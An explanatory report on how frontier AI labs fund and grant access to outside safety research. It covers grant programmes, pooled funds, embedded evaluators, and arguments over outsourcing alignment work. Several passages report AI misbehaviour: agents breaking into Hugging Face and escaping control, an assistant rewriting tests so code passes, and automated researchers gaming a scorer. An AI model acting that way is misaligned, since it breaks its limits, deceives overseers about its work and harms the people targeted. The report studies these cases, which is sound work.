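# How frontier AI labs fund outside safety research, and what they release or keep

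## What frontier labs and outside safety researchers each have

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. These labs employ their own safety researchers and also fund some safety research by outsiders, including academics, staff of small nonprofits and independent researchers. They also decide how much of their models, data and findings these outsiders may see. A lab can therefore fund a study, supply its materials and be its subject.

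### Terms

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology adds, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that the system should do so without unintentional or harmful behaviour. For example, a user might ask a coding assistant to repair a program so that it passes its automatic tests. The assistant fails to find the bug, so it rewrites the tests to make the program pass. This satisfies the wording of the request but leaves the program broken.

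A much larger failure of roughly this kind happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents (AI systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes this as an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and gave a slightly different account in August, saying the agents seemed mainly to be working out how the test's scorer operated.

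Safety research is research meant to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems, and alignment is one part of it. How widely one draws the boundary changes the count. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, included work on products already in use, where an earlier dataset had kept to technical work done before release. On the wide definition they found 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities accounted for 795 and the companies for 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities did. (An OpenAI model, o3-mini, helped to sort the papers.)

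Capability research aims to make models able to do more, and it overlaps with safety research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) gives cyber skills as an example, since a model that can find and patch a weakness in a defender's software can also help an attacker exploit it. A dual-use result is a finding that improves safety but also makes models more capable, more profitable or easier to misuse.

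A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open weights. The leading labs mostly keep the weights of their strongest models and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets users send text to the company's servers and receive the model's answer. Researchers using an API can observe what a model does but very little of how it does it. Some interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) needs the weights themselves, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The same framework acknowledges that even with open weights, outsiders can't repeat the training from the start without the training data and the training code.

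### What the research needs, and who holds it

A safety project needs money, a well-stated problem, models and the computing power to run them, internal records, and freedom to publish. Labs come closest to having all of these. Everyone else has some and has to borrow or do without the rest.

Money is the most widely spread resource. The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth. Philanthropies also pay for work that a lab might not want to commission. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported Strauss and colleagues, who concluded that companies severely neglect the harms their products cause once in use.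 Labs can still draw on much larger sums. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate models, which is more than twenty-five times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

Stating a research problem well is hard because it requires knowing where models go wrong, which labs tend to see first. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before the public has access to it, and outside researchers cannot frame questions about behaviour that nobody outside the company has seen.

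However, OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that labs "do not retain a comparative advantage" in many kinds of useful alignment research. It lists computational complexity, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science among the subjects that the Alignment Project covers. Experts in those subjects are mostly in universities, and they lack someone to translate a lab's problem into a question their methods can address.

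Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), and the research group Epoch AI identified none that came from academia. In a 2024 survey cited in the same paper, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run models) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting more in the cloud. Public computing facilities help some academic researchers, but those at universities in the top American research tier made up about 71% of users of the national systems from 2014 to 2023.

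Having only four GPUs may be less of a handicap than it seems. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, used a median of four. The mean was 46, so a few projects used far more than the rest. However, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that the median computing capacity reported in papers at leading language-processing conferences grew almost fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, with the highest capacities concentrated in papers that had industry authors. A shortage of chips probably keeps academics from studying particular questions, such as how behaviour changes over the course of a very large training run, but leaves much of the field open to them.

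Outside researchers have no substitute for the companies' internal records. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies have logs of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods that shaped a model's behaviour after its first training, and the results of in-house tests. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals, chains of thought (the working text that a model writes before it answers) or even basic documentation. That has begun to change. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer supplied its most capable internal models with their raw chains of thought. By the autumn, two labs had agreed to take in embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the company.

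Governments are the only outsiders with subpoena power, and by one side's account it has not worked very well so far. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

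As a rough rule, researchers with more access to a lab have less freedom to publish what they learn. A professor with a university salary and an ordinary API account can publish any experimental results, but may not have much to publish. Those who get more access usually have to sign an agreement first. Reuters journalists, whose report ran in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with labs also tightly limit access and require company approval before publication.

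### Four acts that pass for one

When a lab is said to be "opening up" its safety work, the phrase can refer to any of four acts:

- paying for research
- publishing a problem
- publishing a solution
- letting outsiders check the lab's own claims

OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project shows that a lab can fund outside research without sharing its methods or unreleased models. The company committed $7.5 million in February 2026. OpenAI says the money let the fund support more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. With the grant, OpenAI did not set a problem from its own files, release a method or show anyone an unreleased model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), the company's Safety Fellowship adds mentorship, computing support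 and API credits but explicitly excludes access to OpenAI's internal systems.

Labs can also do each of the other acts separately. Thinking Machines Lab published a list of open safety questions in August 2026 and offered up to $50,000 in credits, but researchers can work on the questions without applying for the credits. A lab can publish a solution, such as a paper on a new training method, without committing to fund anyone or let anyone inspect its models. For METR's risk report, companies submitted to outside checking but kept the right to approve which non-public facts went into the public version.

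Funding research does not guarantee that it will be published. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large labs, described in *Latest from the FMF* a set of about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help with bacterial weapons. The dataset and the papers about it were being held back, reasonably, for an information-hazard review to assess whether publishing them would help someone do harm.

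Keeping the acts apart is useful because people who credit a lab for one tend to credit it for the others too. A generous grant budget is not evidence that a lab's models are safe, and an outside audit does not help a doctoral student who cannot pay for computing time.

### Timeline, 2023 to November 2026

- **March 2023:** OpenAI launches GPT-4 and, by OpenAI's own account, begins supporting outside evaluations of early model versions.
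- **October 2023:** The Frontier Model Forum launches the AI Safety Fund, according to a notice that Granted AI reproduces.
- **April 2024:** The fund starts its first round of grants, by the chronology in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.
- **Summer 2025:** The UK AI Security Institute announces the Alignment Project.
- **December 2025:** The AI Safety Fund names new grantees.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI joins the Alignment Project, which awards its first 60 grants, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announces.
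- **April 2026:** OpenAI opens applications for its Safety Fellowship.
- **May 2026:** METR publishes its Frontier Risk Report.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
- **August 2026:** METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, publish their investigation of the attack. Thinking Machines Lab announces its grants.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic and OpenAI pledge to admit embedded assessors. AI executives sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
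- **October 2026:** METR staff receive employee-like access at Anthropic, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports.
- **November 2026:** OpenAI names four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California sues OpenAI on the same day.

### Who else learns from a well-described problem

To find out why a model learned to cheat, a researcher needs to know which tasks the lab trained it on, with what rewards, and in what order. Competitors would like to know the same things. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of the information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive, and partly because some of it could help malicious users.

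Even small disclosures to outside evaluators can reveal a lab's trade secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. An evaluator who works for several labs may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think safeguards already common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and audit trails, can probably contain both risks. Cases are harder when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that these cases end in arguments and redactions.

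METR and Redwood's researchers wrote candidly about the weak points of their Hugging Face investigation, including their heavy reliance on AI agents whose judgement was worse than a human's. Scientists need to know about these weaknesses to build on the work, but critics can use them too. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, November 2026) quoted the same admissions as grounds for doubting the study. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but the quotations are accurate enough to be damaging.

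California's complaint contrasts OpenAI's public assurances about its testing with the company's admission to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report from Headwaters Wire, reports that the complaint also says about 1,200 agents were on a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Those figures match the ones METR's outside investigation made public in August. The year before, Strauss and colleagues had warned that releasing usage logs and training data might expose companies to liability, and had suggested legal safe harbours for labs that open such material to researchers.

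It is doubtful that saying less is a lab's safest course, though its lawyers might conclude that from all this. One of California's complaints in the same lawsuit is that OpenAI withheld details of the other incidents. OpenAI's defence, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, relies on what the company did publish: its own technical report and the independent one it commissioned. Withholding details also doesn't reliably keep an incident secret. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report, notes that AI firms have disclosed some agent breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them. No court has yet ruled on California's allegations, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI will be worse off for what it disclosed than if it had said less.

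## Arguments for and against handing alignment problems to outsiders

Given those risks, a lab could reasonably keep its alignment problems to itself and hire more people to solve them. Critics of this approach include people who work at the labs.

### Who gives up least by doing the work

OpenAI justifies its grant to the Alignment Project partly by comparative advantage, the idea from trade economics that a job should go to whoever gives up the least by doing it, even if someone else would do it better. Suppose that in a month a lab researcher could either run four useful experiments on an unreleased model or prove two useful theorems, while a professor with no access to the model could prove one theorem. The lab researcher is the better theorist, but gives up two experiments that nobody else can run for each theorem. The professor gives up no experiments, so it makes sense for the professor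 to do the theory.

OpenAI says labs are in a unique position to do research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams can explore theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. It adds that today's main methods may not scale as expected, in which case the field would need foundational research that never relied on them.

The best reply is that a lab can hire the professor, who then gets access to its models too. Being well suited to a subject also doesn't guarantee results. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of what the companies research and why, suggests that academia might be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, yet teams at OpenAI and Anthropic made much of the early progress in that field.

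Hiring also has limits, because employees mostly work on what their company needs. Strauss and colleagues found that company research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. A professor who wants to study what happens to users after release may have more freedom at a university, but less data.

### Mistakes that don't repeat each other

OpenAI also says it wants outside work that is "uncorrelated" with its own. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why correlation matters with ten imagined papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Readers who treat the papers as independent will feel very safe, but all ten might rest on the same theory of how models behave.

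Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten papers has a one in five chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one theory that has a one in five chance of being false, the chance that they all fail together is one in five.

Colleagues who share tools and read each other's drafts probably share more assumptions than strangers do, so a second team elsewhere is more useful than a second team in the same lab. But outside teams aren't automatically independent. They read the same literature and test the same few open-weight models, and many now use the same AI systems to write their code. Funders who want teams whose errors are independent have to select for that, for example by paying people from different disciplines, as the Alignment Project does.

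### Who pays for a result that everyone can use

Safety research can go unfunded even when its results would be well worth the cost. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage AI training data, describes the safety of AI systems as a public good, partly because one person's benefit from it doesn't reduce the benefit to others. Developers therefore have an incentive to free-ride by waiting for someone else to pay for the research and then using the results.

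If a method for detecting deception costs $30 million to develop and is worth $20 million to each of four labs, it is worth $80 million in total, but a lab that pays for it alone loses $10 million. If all four split the cost, each pays $7.5 million and ends up $12.5 million ahead. However, a lab that contributes nothing while the others pay gains the full $20 million.

| Labs that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each lab that stays out |
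|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 12.5 | none stays out |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | −10 | 20 |

When only two labs remain in the pool, neither has a reason to leave, because the other won't continue alone and both would lose their gain of 5. Two labs could therefore end up paying while the other two ride free, which is unfair but does produce the method. Or nobody might pay, since no lab wants to go first. A rule that the pool goes ahead only if all four join would remove the free ride, because a lab that stayed out would get nothing.

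The bargaining is harder for real labs because they don't know in advance what a result will be worth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies tend to underinvest in safety research because, like basic science, it has high upfront costs and large spillovers. It also points out that the labs share a reputation, so one lab's "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole sector. Each lab therefore has some reason to care whether its rivals' models are safe, but the rivals get much of the benefit of any work it does to make them safer.

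One reply is that companies have private reasons to invest in safety, because customers dislike products that go wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so each agency has a reason to pay for extra safety training. A safer chatbot also lowers the agency's costs and helps it take business from the others. In the model, this competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

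The supplier may still spend too little on safety training. The training improves every agency's chatbot, but the fees the supplier can negotiate recover only part of that benefit. Frontier labs are in the same position, so the free-rider problem remains even in a market where customers prefer safer products. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

Market incentives do less to protect people who are neither suppliers nor customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of someone whose likeness appears in AI-generated intimate images, where the harm falls on the victim and mostly not on the company that built the system. A race to be first could weaken these incentives further. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms expect enormous value from being first to build artificial general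 intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level). In the model, each firm puts a smaller share of its resources into safety as more firms enter the race.

Another reply is that the free-rider argument supports pooling money, which the labs could spend on a joint project of their own. Competition law makes that awkward. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), people at the labs worry that working with competitors will attract antitrust scrutiny, and Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what they permit. Paying separately into a government-run fund probably carries less antitrust risk, since the labs don't have to make agreements with one another.

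Outside researchers are also more likely to publish, and a result is a public good only if it is published. *On closed-door AI safety research* says that when labs keep safety work to themselves, rivals release models that a withheld method would have made safer, teams duplicate each other's work, and outsiders have to guess what the labs have already tried. It acknowledges that some labs may just lack the time to write up their findings.

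### Checks by people who don't profit from the answer

Buyers can't easily tell a safe model from an unsafe one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) observes that companies have an incentive to underinvest in safety when customers can't find out how likely a product is to fail. A trustworthy outside check would give customers that information, and labs that had invested in safety would benefit.

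Zaremba makes a similar case in *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the OpenAI Foundation. He recalls that electricity became safe partly through independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. He says that AI companies already invest heavily in the safety of their models, but that independent institutions are also needed to evaluate those models.

Even an honest lab can miss serious problems in its own models. After cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It's unclear whether outsiders would have caught it. Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult, and an outsider with less access would have found it harder still. Independence removes a motive for overlooking problems but doesn't make an evaluator better at finding them, and an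 evaluator who relies on labs for fees or access isn't fully independent.

This is also an argument for paying evaluators, and it says little about whether to fund a cryptographer.

### The models are inside the labs

The most obvious objection to outside research is that many alignment problems appear only in models that outsiders don't have and couldn't build. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars. Plenty of people are interested, though, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

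Outsiders usually work on small open-weight models and hope that their findings carry over to large ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a case where they didn't. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of refining existing methods. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after a further five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

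The best method also worked on mathematics problems (0.94) and less well on coding (0.47). But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using its real training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. This is only one result, from one method with a simple way of scoring it. Still, a university team with the same method would have published the 0.97 result and could not have run the Sonnet 4 test.

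Better access would partly answer this objection. It mostly doesn't apply to theoretical work, since researchers don't need access to a powerful system to prove something about how to check its work.

### Lateness and supervision

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that alignment research has to keep pace with AI progress, and outside research is slow by that standard. The AI Safety Fund began its first round of grants about six months after its launch, and the Alignment Project made its first awards roughly six months after it was announced. Researchers then have to recruit students, do the work and get it through peer review, which can easily take another year or two. By then the model they studied is several versions old, so a finding about its quirks may be useless before it is published.

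The reply is that some results, such as theorems in complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute), will hold for next year's models as well as this year's. The slow pace of research is also a reason to start early. But if labs automate most AI research within a few years, a theorist with a five-year plan may still finish too late to influence the systems that matter most.

Supervising outside projects also takes time from the people who understand a lab's alignment problems best, whom the lab most needs for its own work. If a lab gave each of the Alignment Project's first 60 projects half a day of expert help a month, that would take 30 working days a month, or about one and a half full-time researchers, not counting the time spent reading applications.

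OpenAI saved staff time by paying into an existing fund, but this arrangement means grantees learn little from the lab about which problems it is struggling with. A lab could instead fund fewer, larger projects, but it would lose some of the variety that was a reason for funding outside researchers.

### Who remains responsible

Economists generally want whoever creates a risk to bear its cost, since that gives them a reason to reduce it. A research grant doesn't shift that cost onto the lab. It could even weaken the lab's incentive to reduce the risk, if the lab trims its own safety work because outsiders have taken some of it on, or if a few million dollars, a small sum for a frontier lab, buys enough goodwill to make regulation seem less urgent.

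Zaremba's essay shows how responsibility for alignment might shift away from labs without anyone intending it. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment. He still calls alignment critical and now considers it one part of a larger effort that also needs independent research, public infrastructure and coordination across the industry. This wider view is sensible, but his historical examples include building codes, which put duties on builders, while a grant puts no duty on the lab that makes it.

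Supporters can answer that a lab can make grants and be liable for harm at the same time. They can also cite Lawfare's warning that even sincere public commitments to safety can weaken under commercial pressure. A lab under pressure can quickly reassign its own safety team, but it can't easily take back money it has already paid to an outside fund. The objection therefore applies mainly to grants that replace something else, and outsiders can rarely see enough of a lab's internal spending to know whether they do.

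### Whether AI systems will do the work instead

If AI systems inside the labs can do alignment research quickly and cheaply, the labs may have little reason to wait for outsiders. The main evidence that they can is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026.

The researchers chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to train it out of a small open-weight model. Each copy read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the outcome, and the copies could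 read each other's results before trying again. They continued for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

A model that starts at 40% and reaches 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers used three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore got zero. They rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they barred Claude from using its own answers, or those of a larger model, as training data.

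Anthropic reports that Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark Claude had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they did better on almost every failure when tested with Petri, an automated audit designed to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

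For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. All had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Claude searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and its best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, and the humans cost $150.

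The comparison overstates Claude's advantage, as Chen and colleagues largely acknowledge. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while Claude's figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. Anthropic's summary compares 85% of the deception gap for Claude with 20% for the humans, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human one. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might also have had stronger ideas.

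In a further test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 that didn't. This result understates what human researchers contributed, because every run began with a review of published research. When the team removed the review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once. Nearly all of Claude's methods for sycophancy (98%) built on a technique that human researchers had published in 2023. Claude was very good at improving published ideas, but for now people still write most of the research it draws on.

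The researchers also ran an experiment that no outsider could, in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The percentages cover only the ten failures, and they come from the kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on.

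A monitor found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. The team did not test whether the improvements survive lengthy further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

A later version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which drops the word "reliably". "Well-characterized" refers to the main limit, which is that Claude needs a benchmark to improve against, and new or rare failures don't have one.

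Bowkis and colleagues think the hardest parts of alignment will never have a good measure of success. Nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to judge what indirect evidence implies, and people often get such judgements wrong. If developers train an AI researcher to win human approval, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same errors, which repeats the problem of the ten papers on a larger scale. Bowkis and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project, so they have some stake in human research, just as Anthropic has a stake in Claude. But Anthropic conceded much of their point in April, when it said that most alignment problems are far less neat than the one it had chosen and that the bottleneck could move from having ideas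 to evaluating them.

Automation may also give the labs less of an advantage than it seems to. Anthropic released the code for its automated researchers, and each experiment in the main study needed one GPU for half an hour. A university group could run the same search on an open-weight model if it could pay for access to Claude.

### Which problems suit whom

The case for handing alignment problems to outsiders is strongest when the work doesn't require access to a private model and the results can't be scored automatically. One example is whether a person could reliably judge a debate between two AI systems that both know more than the person does. A mathematician or a cognitive scientist can work on this question for years without the answer going out of date. All the labs would benefit from an answer, so none has much reason to pay for the work alone.

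The lab's own staff should handle failures that emerge partway through a large training run. They have the model and the training records, and they may have only days to act before the next version replaces that model. An outside grant would arrive too late, and outsiders studying a small open-weight model might never see the problem.

Well-measured failures such as sycophancy increasingly look like work for automated researchers, which a lab or a university can run. That leaves people to build the benchmarks and find the failures that the benchmarks miss. Outsiders could do much of this work, particularly those who study how people use AI products.

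The hardest problem to assign is deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe to release. The lab profits from a favourable answer, which is a strong reason to involve an outsider. But most of the evidence is inside the lab, so the outsider would need far more access than most get.

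## How money from the labs reaches outside researchers

A lab can make grants to outside safety researchers itself or pay into a pooled fund, where several donors contribute and a separate body chooses the grants. Money also comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and from philanthropists, some of whom hold shares in the labs.

The announced sums are hard to compare because they refer to different stages of funding. A pledge is a public promise to spend money, an award commits money to a named recipient, and a payment is money the recipient has received. Labs publicise their pledges immediately, but evidence of payment can take much longer to appear. OpenAI's nonprofit signed its 2024 tax return in November 2025, so a grant it paid early in 2024 could have taken nearly two years to appear there.

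| Programme | Who pays | Who chooses topics and projects | Sum | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | OpenAI | $10 million | Pledged; payments of $1.9 million traceable |
| Wellbeing evaluations (2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic | $5 million | Pledged; applications closed in September 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropies | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | Over $10 million | Two rounds awarded |
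| Alignment Project (2025) | Public bodies, companies and philanthropies | UK AI Security Institute | Over £27 million | Awarded to 60 projects |
| AI Resilience programme (2026) | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | Awards close to final in mid-2026 |
| Support for Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder | Coefficient Giving | $36 million | Awarded |

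### Grants straight from a lab

In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. A graduate student could receive $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

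OpenAI chose the topics for the grants. It was most interested in weak-to-strong generalization (how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor), interpretability, and scalable oversight (using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems). It also invited proposals on honesty, testing and other subjects. The programme belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company dissolved in May 2024, about five months after announcing the grants.

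At least some of the money reached universities. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports a $950,000 superalignment grant to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2024. A funder database in Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons* lists that grant and another $950,000 grant to Carnegie Mellon University. It dates both to 2025, but its Berkeley entry otherwise matches the grant Observer reports. The two grants total $1.9 million, or 19% of the pledge.

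In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit reported paying $7,610,333 in grants, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund. It therefore can't have paid more than about $6.6 million in Fast Grants that year, and the real figure must be lower because it also funded projects on "economic empowerment". The nonprofit reported no grants to individuals or foreign organisations, so if the student fellowships went ahead in 2024, the money must have passed through American institutions or come from the company or Schmidt.

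The other evidence is thinner. A second funder database, Impala's *OpenAI Inc*, lists about 20 grants from the nonprofit in 2024, with a median of about $110,000. AllMind AI's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, an automated news summary, reports that most of the money went to safety research at more than a dozen universities. For 2023, OpenAI reported only $2.6 million in grants and named Duke University and several journalism organisations among its partners, as expected if the Fast Grants hadn't started paying out.

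OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of recipients or an account of what they found, so it is hard to tell whether the programme was worth $10 million, or even whether OpenAI and Schmidt spent that much.

Anthropic attached clearer conditions to the $5 million it offered in August 2026 for tests of how AI models affect their users' wellbeing. One such test might check whether a model gives ordinary dieting advice to someone who described an eating disorder earlier in the conversation. Along with the money, grantees get access to Anthropic's models and technical support, and they must publish their tests as open source for any developer to use. Vota (2026) reports in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* that grants will typically run from $500,000 to $1.5 million, enough for three to ten teams. Vota adds that Anthropic will not veto or delay findings, and that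 grantees must disclose the funding in everything they publish.

These terms give grantees control of their results, but Anthropic still decides what kind of test to fund. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks applicants to define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, measure both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, involve clinical experts, and use realistic conversations that develop over many messages. These criteria seem sensible, but a psychologist who thinks chatbots shouldn't offer emotional support at all might struggle to express that view in a test where models lose points for refusing. Anthropic planned to tell applicants by 5 October whether they could submit full proposals, so the tests probably won't be ready for some time.

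The programme is tiny beside the company's income. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Those three months contain 2,208 hours, so Anthropic took in about $7.7 million an hour:

$16.96 billion / 2,208 hours ≈ $7.7 million an hour

$5 million / $7.7 million an hour ≈ 39 minutes

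Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so its revenue wasn't spare cash. But it has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, so it could afford a much larger programme.

OpenAI has run similar competitions. It offered up to $2 million for research into AI and mental health, received more than 1,000 entries and had its own experts review them (OpenAI, *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, 2025). In August 2026 it chose 14 projects on economic opportunity and social resilience from more than 400 proposals. These projects share $1 million in cash, or about $71,000 each, and up to another $1 million in API credits (The Korea Times, *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research*, 2026). OpenAI expects results in 2027.

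Credits are worth less to a researcher than the same amount in cash because they can't pay salaries and can be spent only on the donor's models. They also cost the lab less than their face value if its prices are above the cost of running the models. According to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*, Anthropic's C$10 million commitment to Canadian research consists largely of credits, with C$1 million in Claude credits for each institution. Anthropic told BetaKit that it won't control the research directions or findings, but institutions with free access to Claude will probably use it more than its competitors. The commitment is for "beneficial and responsible applications" of AI, which covers much more than safety, so not all of it should be counted as safety funding.

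### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund puts more distance between labs and the researchers they fund. Its donors are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Patrick J. McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They pledged more than $10 million in total. The fund has not announced how much each donor pledged, but OpenAI's nonprofit paid in $1 million of the total in 2024.

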